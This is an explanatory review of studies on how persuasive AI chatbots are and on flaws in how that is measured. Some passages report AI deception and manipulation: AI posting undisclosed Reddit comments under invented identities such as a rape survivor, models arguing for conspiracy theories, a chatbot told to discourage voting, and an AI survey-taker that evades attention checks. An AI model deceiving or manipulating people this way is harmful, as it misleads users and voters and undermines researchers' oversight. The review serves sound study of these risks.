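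The meta-analysis is weak support for the explanation, though Tadepalli may be right about the newer studies. The combined model estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit the data too closely to be reliable. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than the more advanced GPT-4, which is hard to believe. All the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 estimates came from single messages, and all the Claude estimates came from conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, debating people in one paper and writing stories about health in another. The apparent advantage of conversation therefore depends on comparing two papers that differed in many other ways.

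The evidence is narrower than the total of 17,422 participants makes it look, because almost half of them came from a single paper by Chen and colleagues. The search ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the pooled average is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Hölbling and colleagues also looked for signs of selective publication. Egger's test, which checks whether small studies give systematically different results from large ones, suggested that they did (p = 0.018). Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies seem to be missing, found none. Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of publication bias was low, but neither method is very reliable with only 12 estimates. The small studies also used different models and topics from the large ones, which could explain the difference in results without any missing studies. There may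 also be less pressure towards one result in this field than in most, since "AI beats humans" and "humans beat AI" are both publishable findings.

The finding of rough parity has held across different sets of studies. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, covered eight studies with 20,184 participants and gave an average difference of 0.01 SD, with an I² of 65 per cent. In *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and also found AI to be as persuasive as humans overall. However, they addressed a broader question, because their definition of AI included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. Their larger sample therefore doesn't give a more precise answer about persuasive chatbots.

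A newer review compares AI with no persuasion at all. In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the AI Trials Observatory, a review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. They plan to keep updating it. According to Velez and colleagues, it shows that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials. This is compatible with the finding of parity between AI and humans, because a skilled human with the same facts and time might achieve a similar reduction.

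An effect this large in nine trials is unlikely to be luck. By the formula above, a study needs only about 78 people per group to detect 0.45 SD with 80 per cent power, so even trials of modest size should detect it without greatly exaggerating its size. It is less clear how far the result applies to other subjects. The facts usually support a chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory, and in the GPT-4o experiments, telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. In an argument about tax rates, both sides can find accurate facts, so there is little reason to expect the same 0.45 SD.

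## Does it matter who the participants are?

A demonstration can look more impressive simply because its participants are easy to persuade. This can happen without dishonesty. A television producer who wants suspense will look for floating voters, and a psychologist who wants to see opinions move in both directions will avoid people at either end of the scale.

### Why undecided people change sides so easily

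Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. An AI then raises every answer by 4 points. In a group whose answers are spread evenly between 45 and 50, the 80 per cent who started above 46 become supporters. In a population whose answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, only the 4 per cent who started between 46 and 50 do.

The calculation in both cases is

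share who change sides = shift × share of people per point just below the threshold

The narrow group has 20 per cent of its members on each point, compared with 1 per cent for the population. The table also includes a polarised population and leaves out people too close to 100 to move the full 4 points.

| Where the answers lie | Shift | Shift in SD | Share who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 45 to 50 | 4 points | 2.8 | 80% |
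| Evenly from 0 to 100 | 4 points | 0.14 | 4% |
| Half from 0 to 20, half from 80 to 100 | 4 points | 0.10 | 0% |

The AI is equally persuasive in every row. The effect in SD units varies because people in the narrow group gave such similar answers that 4 points is large relative to their spread. Reporting the effect in standard deviations instead of switched votes therefore doesn't solve the problem.

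A forced final choice makes this problem worse. In the Dispatches mock election, someone who leaned only slightly towards Labour still gave Labour a whole vote. If the ballot had included "still undecided", the producers might have reported a much less dramatic count.

Undecided people may also move further than others because they have thought less about the subject or care less about it. In that case the AI really does have a larger effect on them, but we can't assume it would have the same effect on people with settled views.

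### Regression to the mean

People who give an unusually high or low answer tend to give a more ordinary one next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because an answer reflects passing moods and careless clicks as well as settled opinions. If the average answer is M, the spread of answers stays the same and a person's two answers have a correlation of r, someone who first answers x will next answer, on average,

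M + r(x − M)

If answers average 50 both times and the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.8, people who first answer 20 will answer 26 on average the second time, even without persuasion. Researchers who picked firm opponents and only compared their answers before and after would wrongly credit the AI with those 6 points. A control group of equally firm opponents would show the same rise.

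The average answer among people in the middle hardly changes over time, but their individual answers still change. Many who start at 48 will be above 50 a week later, even if they hear no argument. Counting switched votes among undecided people is therefore especially risky without a control group.

### Choosing people because they are unsure

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) deliberately recruited uncertain people for *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded version of the GPT-4o conspiracy paper. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained their doubts. A language model checked that the description expressed real uncertainty, and anyone who failed could try once more. Participants then rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued.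 After all exclusions, 3,996 Americans remained across four experiments.

Studying people who were uncertain about the theory made sense because they could move both ways. Committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways, so if an AI had more success with one group, the cause could be the kind of person rather than the direction of persuasion. The table shows the average change in belief after a conversation with an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory.

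| AI model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safety restrictions | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, lowered belief in the theory by 14 points even when instructed to raise it, because it usually argued against the theory.

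These effects are large, but they concern views that are unusually easy to change. Participants each came up with a theory they were undecided about, rather than responding to a subject the researchers had chosen, and most people could probably think of such a theory. The result shows how far AI can move people where they are least sure, and Costello and colleagues say that sceptics and firm believers still need to be studied separately.

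The narrow starting range also inflates the effects in SD units. The rise of 13.6 points equals 1.19 SD, which implies that the starting answers had an SD of only about 11 points. In a population with an SD of 25, the same rise would be 0.54 SD. Points are therefore the better unit for comparing this experiment with others.

One participant initially rated the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49. This person rated it at 99 after talking to standard GPT-4o, and at 10 after a second conversation that corrected the false evidence. The swing would look astonishing on television, but it also suggests that the opinion was weakly held, since a few minutes of text could move it so far in either direction.

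The experiments had no control group that talked about something else. Costello and colleagues justify this by pointing to earlier studies in which such conversations hardly changed belief in conspiracy theories. Because participants were randomly assigned, the difference between the two groups, 25.7 points for the unrestricted GPT-4o, is still a sound estimate. It is less certain how much of that difference came from raising belief and how much from lowering it. If belief would have risen by 2 points anyway, the AI raised it by 11.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 14.1 when arguing against it, so arguing against the theory would have been more effective.

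### A forum for people who want a challenge

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had asked for counterarguments. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their view, even partly, they can give its writer an award called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments there without telling users that an AI had written them.

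According to the researchers' draft, three versions of the AI won a delta from the original poster in 9 to 18 per cent of cases, while human commenters won one in about 3 per cent. News reports turned this into the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

That comparison is weak because the researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI versions and none to a human persuader. The human figure came from ordinary users, who may have replied late, written only a hasty sentence or chosen harder posts. A fair test would have randomly assigned some posts to people given the same time and instruction to win a delta.

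The forum's users are also unusual, because its rules require posters to be open to changing their minds and its culture rewards them for admitting that they have. Few voters read a campaign leaflet with the same openness. A delta can mark a small concession, such as accepting an exception to a general rule, so a rate of 18 per cent doesn't mean that 18 per cent of posters abandoned their position.

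In some comments the AI also posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, which gave it an advantage that an honest persuader would lack. Readers who changed their minds may have responded to the invented experience as much as to the argument.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and filed a complaint, since their rules banned undisclosed AI comments and nobody had consented to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. Secrecy had one scientific benefit, because users behaved as they normally would on the forum. However, that decision not to publish left only a short draft, with no peer-reviewed paper to check its claims against.

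### Voters in three elections

Most participants in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) already favored a candidate. In August and September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned which candidate the AI supported and whether the conversation concerned policy or personal character. Participants chose the policy or character trait that mattered most to them.

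The researchers told the AI each participant's starting preference. They instructed it to increase support for its candidate, encourage that candidate's supporters to vote, and discourage opponents from voting. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the study's instructions described it as neutral.

In 2025 the team ran similar experiments before the Canadian federal election and the Polish presidential election. The AI supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. Some participants in these experiments talked to an AI with an extra restriction, such as a ban on using facts. The table covers only those who talked to the standard version, and each effect is the difference between people who talked to opposing AIs.

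| Election | Participants | Candidate preference, 0–100 | Stated vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 766 of 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 523 of 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

None of these experiments had a neutral conversation as a control, so each figure is the sum of the effects of two AIs arguing for opposing candidates. In Canada and Poland, each AI moved the average preference by about 5 points. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives a shift of about 10 points in those countries, but that figure is for voters who initially opposed the AI's candidate. In the US, where the AI discussed policy, it moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. About a third of the US effect remained a month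 later.

Banning the AI from using facts cut the difference between the groups from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and to 2 in Poland. The ban applied to randomly chosen participants from the same pool, so the smaller difference shows that what the AI wrote mattered as well as who read it.

Lin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the smaller US effect. Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and had only two main candidates to choose from. The AI in the US also had the awkward task of winning over opponents while discouraging them from voting. These explanations are all plausible, but the experiments don't separate them. An estimate from any one country is therefore a poor guide to voters in general.

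The Polish experiment also shows that a forced choice can increase the measured effect. In Poland, the two leading candidates meet in a runoff if nobody wins a majority in the first round. The effect on Nawrocki's vote was 6.3 points when the researchers asked about the first round, with its full list of candidates, and 13.3 points when they asked the same people to imagine a runoff between Nawrocki and Trzaskowski. In the runoff question, supporters of the other candidates had to pick one of the two, and many probably had no strong preference. The question was reasonable because the runoff did take place, but reporting only that answer would have more than doubled the apparent effect.

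### What the referees objected to

Nature published the referees' reports and the team's replies under the manuscript's original title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee argued that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than voters in a real campaign. The team agreed that people who sign up for AI studies might show larger effects, and added this caveat to the paper.

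Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper before writing their commentary on it, questioned the preference scale because it forced a contrast between two candidates. An answer of 50 could mean liking both, disliking both or not caring. The team replied that it had also asked how people would vote, with third candidates and abstention as options, and had found effects of similar size. That answers the objection well for the US, but the Polish runoff shows that the range of options can still matter a lot.

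Another referee pointed out that a voter can easily move from 100 to 98, and asked how many people had actually switched. The vote question provides a partial answer. After the conversation, the share of Americans intending to vote for the AI's candidate was about 2 points higher when the AI supported Harris and 1.4 points higher when it supported Trump. But these are net changes, and they include people who had not intended to vote or had favoured someone else.

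The referees also doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points justified the phrase "meaningful influence on election outcomes". The team defended it by citing the larger effects in Canada and Poland and the possibility of using such chatbots at scale. The experiments do not show how many voters would agree to talk to one.

### Do firm opinions resist persuasion?

Most of the evidence suggests that AI can move people who oppose its position, so undecided people may not always be the easiest to persuade. Lin and colleagues found larger shifts among people who initially opposed the AI's candidate than among supporters. Vargiu and Nai report that in the 77,000-person study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive version of the AI moved opinions by 16 points on average and by 26 among people who had disagreed.

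Part of this pattern arises because someone who already rates Harris at the top of the scale can't move further towards her, however good the argument. Opponents have more room to move and may also have heard less of the case for her.

Regression to the mean can exaggerate the pattern in before-and-after comparisons. A Trump supporter who starts at 100 can only move towards Harris. Any such movement looks like a success for the pro-Harris AI and a failure for the pro-Trump AI, even if neither had any effect. Lin and colleagues themselves suggest that regression explains why some Poles who had been 100 per cent certain to vote became slightly less certain.

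The researchers don't apply the same reasoning to a more surprising result. When the pro-Nawrocki AI avoided facts, Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his rival, and the researchers write that the AI "caused" this. It may have, but people near the end of a scale would tend to move in that direction anyway. A control group of Nawrocki supporters who talked about cooking would have shown whether the AI was responsible.

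The team's experiment on a less familiar subject gives cleaner evidence. Shortly before the November 2024 election, 501 people gave their views on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The researchers divided them by strength of opinion and used a control group for those with strong views:

- Among 99 strong opponents, an AI arguing for the measure raised support by 14.8 points compared with the control group.
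- Among 209 strong supporters, an AI arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points.
- The 193 people with more moderate views talked to an AI arguing for or against, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart, or about 11 points each way if both AIs were equally effective.

Firm opinions moved, and by these estimates strong opponents moved at least as far as moderates. But the sample of opponents was small, and the 95 per cent interval for their shift runs from 6 to 24 points. The researchers removed a planned remark about the difference between opponents and supporters after a referee asked them to correct for the number of tests they had run and the difference was no longer significant.

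The effects were also much larger for psychedelics than for the presidential race. People had probably heard less about psychedelics than about Trump, so familiarity with a subject may matter more than how firmly someone answers a question about it.

Two other experiments found persuasion among people who already had opinions. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversations partly corrected it in every group, but a short warning that the AI was biased against the participant's party reduced the effect by 28 per cent. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written messages changed attitudes even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

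A demonstration that counts switched votes among undecided people is still flawed. Opponents may move further on the scale than undecided people and still be less likely to cross the middle. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* accurately describes voters moving "toward their less preferred candidate", which is different from voting for that candidate.

Trust in AI may predict who can be persuaded better than political identity does. Across the four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent AI users and more educated people moved somewhat less. Party, ideology and age made no reliable difference. Lin and colleagues also found larger effects among people who trusted AI and smaller ones among people more involved in politics. A sample that matches the electorate on age and party could therefore still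 lead to an overestimate if it contains too many people who trust AI.

### Paid volunteers and artificial respondents

Most of these participants take online surveys for money. They are used to following instructions and reading to the end, and some choose a study because it mentions AI. Random assignment can't correct for how they differ from people who would never sign up.

Some respondents may not be people. Costello and colleagues recruited through Cint, a marketplace for survey participants, and acknowledge that such marketplaces supply many inattentive, duplicate and bot-like respondents. They used several layers of screening and blocked participants from pasting text into the chat. Their main estimates hardly changed when they made the screening stricter or looser.

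Screening is becoming harder, however. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, the political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) describes building an AI program that takes surveys with a consistent invented identity. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. It could also work out what a researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly.

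Such programs could push an estimate in either direction. If a share b of the respondents are artificial, the measured effect is

(1 − b) × effect on people + b × effect on programs

Suppose the AI moves real people by 5 points and one respondent in ten is a program. If the programs' answers don't shift, the measured effect falls to 4.5 points. If their answers shift by 30 points, it rises to 7.5. Random assignment doesn't remove this error, because only the programs in the treatment group have something to react to.

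When Lin and colleagues excluded 65 Americans who had failed an attention check, the effect barely changed, rising from 2.9 to 3.0 points. This suggests that careless participants didn't distort the result much, but it doesn't rule out distortion by programs like Westwood's, which would have passed the check. Such programs were probably less of a danger in the summer of 2024 than they are now. Researchers can reduce the risk by recruiting through addresses or official records and confirming identities, though this costs more. The Dispatches producers were better placed here than many academics, since they knew that all 25 of their participants were real.

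## Did participants change their minds or give the expected answer?

Participants may say a chatbot changed their minds when it didn't, because they think the researchers expect it to. Psychologists worried about such demand effects long before chatbots existed.

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how far people will go to help a researcher. When Orne asked acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, they asked why. People who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" when given the same instruction. In another trial, participants received 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and were told to keep working. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, but they convinced Orne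 that participants want a study to succeed and try to be a "good subject". He thought they did this largely without realising it, so a demand effect need not involve lying.

### Why a persuasive chatbot might create demand

Orne singled out before-and-after tests as especially revealing, because people who take the same test twice with something in between know that the researcher expects a change. Most experiments on AI persuasion work this way. A participant rates a policy at 30 out of 100, reads several messages arguing for it, and then sees the same question again a few minutes later. The participant can easily tell which way the chatbot was pushing. Answering 30 again might feel stubborn or inattentive, while moving to 40 has no downside.

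A control group doesn't solve this problem. The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, explain why with an equation that amounts to

measured effect = true effect + demand in treatment group − demand in control group

If both groups feel the same pressure to give the expected answer, its effects cancel out. But a control group that chats about cooking has no reason to think that anyone wants it to support a tram line. If the AI really moves people by 4 points and they add another 3 to be obliging, the measured effect will be 7 points. Random assignment can't prevent this, because participants learn which answer is expected of them from the persuasion itself.

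Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, point out that demand effects in laboratory experiments came mainly from subtle cues that researchers gave in person, which an online questionnaire removes. A television presenter who asks participants face to face whether they have changed their minds brings those cues back. Participants also know that they have an audience and that answering "no" makes a dull scene. The observer's identity can matter too. De Quidt and colleagues cite an experiment in Sierra Leone in which a white foreigner's presence changed how much money people gave away. Dispatches partly avoided this problem by hiding its purpose until after the mock vote.

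### When the bias runs the other way

Some participants resist giving the expected answer. Orne suspected that hints have the most effect when they are clear but not blatant, and that people who become fully aware of what the researcher wants may "lean over backwards to be honest". Others dislike doing what researchers expect of them. An AI that pushes too hard could therefore seem less persuasive than it is.

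The wish to look consistent has a similar effect. Someone who tells a researcher that they firmly oppose a policy may not want to admit ten minutes later that an AI changed their mind, particularly on camera. Asking people for their views beforehand makes a study more precise, but it also makes them want to stay consistent with what they said.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers 0.21 SD in the expected direction, but in a new study the effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.46 SD in the opposite direction to 0.89 SD in the expected one. Researchers therefore can't correct for the effect of such cues by subtracting a standard amount from every result.

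### How researchers look for demand

The simplest precaution is to have the control group chat about an unrelated topic, such as cooking, but this doesn't account for the pressure to agree with the chatbot.

Researchers can also hide the purpose of the study by mixing the important question in with irrelevant ones or inventing a cover story. In one study of racial attitudes, researchers told participants that the study was about "people and places in the news". This is harder when participants talk to a chatbot, because ten minutes of arguments for one side reveal the purpose.

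Researchers can check whether the disguise worked by asking participants afterwards what they thought was going on. Velez and colleagues had participants in their eight-week experiment rate the chatbot's persuasive intent. Orne warned that such questions can produce a "pact of ignorance", in which participants pretend not to have guessed the purpose and researchers are happy to believe them. *The good-subject effect* (2008) also suggested that questions about suspicion may not reveal what participants knew. It found that people's tendency to confirm the hypothesis depended partly on their attitude to the experimenter, which is another reason to worry about a charming presenter.

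A better approach is to put the final question in a later survey, sent to the same people under another name, that looks unrelated to the persuasion. Someone who exaggerated to please the first researcher has little reason to do so for an apparent stranger. If the effect survives, the wish to please is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it disappears, participants may have only been polite at first, or they may have changed their minds and then changed them back. A disguised survey the next day would separate these possibilities better than one a month later.

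De Quidt and colleagues created demand on purpose by telling some participants that the researchers expected people to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and others that they expected less. If an open statement moves answers only slightly, the unspoken hints in an ordinary experiment probably move them even less.

In a hypothetical version for AI persuasion, researchers randomly split the treatment group and the control group into three parts each. One part hears nothing about expectations, one hears that the researchers expect more support for the tram line, and one hears that they expect less. The table gives average support on a scale from 0 to 100.

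| What the researchers say they expect | Chat about the tram line | Chat about cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 50 |
| More support | 58 | 51 |
| Less support | 54 | 48 |

The ordinary estimate of the effect is 56 − 50, or 6 points. The lower bound applies if demand raised support in the treatment group and lowered it in the control group. It compares the tram group that heard "less" with the cooking group that heard "more", which gives 54 − 51, or 3 points. The upper bound applies if demand had the opposite effects, and the reverse comparison gives 58 − 48, or 10 points. Apart from sampling error, the true effect should be between 3 and 10 points, so demand alone couldn't explain the result.

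The method assumes that participants do not, on the whole, do the opposite of what the researchers say they expect, and that the open signal is at least as strong as the hidden one. De Quidt and colleagues found good support for the first assumption, but the second is less certain when a chatbot has argued its case for ten minutes.

De Quidt and colleagues tested the method on about 19,000 people in 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. The gap between people who heard "more" and people who heard "less" averaged 0.13 SD. When the researchers instead said "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less, the gap averaged 0.6 SD and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. Participants can change their behaviour a lot when asked to, but just telling them what the researchers expect has much less influence.

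### What happens when participants know the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. In one experiment, participants chose between news stories from different outlets. Some were told that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and others were told the reverse. Neither statement reliably shifted participants' choices in the stated direction, and the other experiments had similar results.

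The researchers then offered a bonus of 25 cents to people whose answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, the bonus raised one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. Among participants from the survey company Qualtrics, it made no detectable difference.

Some people might have guessed the hypothesis without help, so Mummolo and Peterson also looked at participants who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment. The treatment effect was 6 points larger among them, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Even if it was real and entirely due to demand, it would only have raised an average effect of 18 points to about 21, because most participants hadn't guessed correctly.

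*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an "ill-intentioned" researcher could manufacture or hide an effect by pushing the two groups in opposite directions. Across four classic findings, tested in a laboratory and on two online platforms, this pressure never eliminated or reversed the finding. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

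These findings apply only partly to chatbots, but they do answer the simplest version of the objection, that participants who can tell what result the researchers want will provide it. Mummolo and Peterson's participants were told the hypothesis and mostly answered as they would have otherwise.

But many of those participants weren't paying attention. In the first two experiments, telling participants the hypothesis raised the share who could later identify it by only 14 and 19 percentage points. If 19 people in 100 learned the purpose and each exaggerated their response by 10 points, the measured effect would rise by 1.9 points, which is easy to miss. Someone who has typed replies to a chatbot for several minutes is much more likely to have noticed which position it was arguing for.

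The social situation also differs from that in these political science experiments, where participants read a short text and answered questions about it. A chatbot asks participants for their reasons, addresses their concerns and thanks them for their honesty, and some may feel it would be rude to remain completely unmoved.

### A disguised follow-up

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran one of the more direct tests of demand effects in AI persuasion. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated their views on US support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale and then chatted with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In the treatment group, the AI tried to move people to the middle option, which was to keep support at its current level. Walter excluded anyone who had already chosen that option.

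After the conversation, 33 per cent of the treatment group had moved towards the middle, compared with 9 per cent of the control group. The effect was about 0.42 SD. Walter considered whether participants had given the answer they thought was expected, because the AI had changed their stated opinions but had not significantly changed what they clicked on afterwards.

About a month later, Walter invited the same people to a survey that looked unrelated. It came from a different researcher account, used a new layout and colour scheme, and included extra questions to hide the important one. About 70 per cent took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. Those who returned had shown nearly the same immediate effect as the full sample, so the lasting effect doesn't seem to be due to dropout among people who had resisted the AI. This is good evidence that at least some of the original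 change was sincere. Some participants may have recognised the question and repeated their last answer, but most people probably don't remember a position on a seven-point scale for a month.

Walter's other arguments are weaker. One is that 0.42 SD is more than three times the 0.13 SD that de Quidt and colleagues found for typical demand. That comparison holds only if the conversation put no more pressure on people than one sentence about what researchers expect. Walter's instructions told the AI to make people like it, to make clear that it thought the moderate position was best, and to end the conversation only once the participant was convinced. Such a conversation may be closer to asking for a favour, which produced an average gap of 0.6 SD in the same study.

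Walter also argues that participants couldn't know whether the researchers wanted them to change their minds or stand firm. This is plausible for some participants, but a chatbot that keeps recommending the same option gives a fairly strong hint.

Walter calls its control chatbot neutral, but instructed it to reinforce participants' existing opinions and make them more confident. Both groups therefore talked to an AI that obviously favored one view, and any wish to please it would have widened the gap between the groups' answers. A control conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cooking, would have given a cleaner estimate of the AI's persuasive effect.

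The second experiment, with 838 people in August 2025, compared three ways of moderating views on immigration: a chat with GPT-4o, a chat with a paid human persuader, and a written list of arguments. Walter found no significant difference between them. If people had mainly been reluctant to disappoint a friendly conversation partner, the chatbot should have moderated views more than the list did, especially since participants enjoyed the chat far more. But the experiment had no untreated group, and Walter reports no disguised follow-up, so some of the movement towards the middle in all three groups could reflect participants giving the expected answer or regression to the mean.

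### Changing what people believe about the chatbot

If participants gave way because they thought an AI was supposed to be persuasive, they should react differently when they think they are talking to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief. Everyone talked to a language model that argued against the belief, but some participants thought it was a human expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

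Similar experiments had slightly different results. In one, from *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind* (Goel, 2025), all participants talked to ChatGPT, but some thought they were talking to a human expert or a layperson. The expert label increased persuasion, while the ChatGPT label did not. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which added a control group, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing that they are AI, not because of it. None of these experiments suggests that the AI label inflates the effect. However, they can't rule out that participants wanted to please the researchers, because the same researchers questioned every group.

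People might still trust an AI more in a study than they would elsewhere. PsyPost, a psychology news site, raises this possibility about the experiments by Chen and colleagues, whose participants knew the AI was part of a scientific study and may have assumed it was neutral.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias made ChatGPT's corrections of economic misconceptions less persuasive. They also examined the conversations and found that participants who had read the warning argued back more instead of losing interest. The warning therefore changed how people responded to the arguments during the conversation, as well as the rating they gave at the end.

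*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a more general warning, which explained that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in participants' views by 48 per cent. That share depends on how one averages across topics. The average change without the warning was 8.4 points, and the warning reduced it by about 2.1 points, or a quarter.

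In the second experiment, some participants also learned which answer the AI would push them towards. This reduced the change by 3.5 points, about the same as the 3.2 points for the general warning. If people generally tried to give the expected answer, telling them what it was should have increased the change.

The half of the effect that disappeared after the warning was not necessarily demand. People who learn that a source is one-sided have good reason to give its arguments less weight, so the warning may have reduced real persuasion. It may also have created new demand, since participants who read a researcher's warning about manipulation could easily infer that the researcher wanted them to resist. A disguised follow-up would help to distinguish these explanations.

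### How much could demand explain?

The table compares three immediate effects of AI conversations with demand effects that researchers have deliberately produced. The percentages assume that demand affects only the treatment group and always favours the AI.

| Effect | Size | Share explained by 0.13 SD of demand | Share explained by 0.21 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 SD | 36% | 58% |
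| Conversation about Ukraine (Walter) | 0.42 SD | 31% | 50% |
| Conversations against conspiracy theories (average of nine trials) | 0.45 SD | 29% | 47% |

A demand effect of 0.6 SD, the average gap when researchers asked for a favour, could explain all three. But both that figure and the 0.13 measure the gap between people pushed in opposite directions, so the shift from the answer people would give unprompted would usually be smaller, perhaps half as large.

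When Lin and colleagues banned their AI from using facts, its effect fell from 10 points to 4 in Canada and from 10 to 2 in Poland, although it still argued for the same candidate and participants still answered the same questions. If participants felt equal pressure to agree with both versions, that pressure can't explain more than about 40 per cent of the original effect in Canada or 20 per cent in Poland. It probably explains less, because an AI without facts can still persuade. But the pressure may not have been equal, since a participant who wants to be agreeable may need a respectable argument as an excuse. According to ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, research on conspiracy theories also found that the AI's factual content was the main reason for its success.

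Demand effects probably explain between none and a third of the immediate effect in a typical anonymous online experiment. This is a judgement from indirect evidence, and a bounding experiment with a persuasive chatbot could prove it wrong. An effect of 0.05 SD could be entirely due to demand, while one of 0.4 SD almost certainly isn't. The estimate doesn't apply to someone answering a presenter on camera, because most of the evidence comes from people alone at a screen.

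## More persuasive than what?

The claim that AI is highly persuasive means little unless we know what the AI was compared with. In the 2026 contest between AI and human experts run by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI moved people about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, 8 points further than ordinary people did, and 5 points further than elite debaters did. Once the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

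### One conversation, four effects

In a hypothetical experiment, an AI argues for the tram line to one randomly chosen group while four other groups do something else.

| What the group does | Average support afterwards (0–100) | Lead of the persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 8 points |
| Chats with an AI about cooking | 51 | 7 points |
| Has a balanced chat with an AI about the tram line | 54 | 4 points |
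| Reads a short AI-written case for the tram line | 55 | 3 points |
| Chats with an AI that argues for the tram line | 58 | |

Suppose a chatbot argues for one side of a debate about a tram line. If a study compares the people who talked to it with people who had no chat, the difference includes the effect of simply using a chatbot. Comparing them with people who chatted about cooking removes that effect. Comparing them with people who had a balanced chat about the tram line also removes the effects of thinking about the issue and learning some facts, which leaves only the effect of arguing for one side.

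The balanced chat is a good control for measuring what a persuasive instruction adds to an ordinary chatbot, but a poor one for measuring how much chatbots influence opinion overall, because a chatbot without that instruction may also influence people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared people who had no conversation, people who discussed an issue with a model in its usual manner, and people whose model was instructed to argue for a side. Persuasion increased at each step, and rose sharply when the model was instructed to argue. Using the ordinary discussion as the control would have hidden that discussion's own influence.

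### Conversation, facts and training

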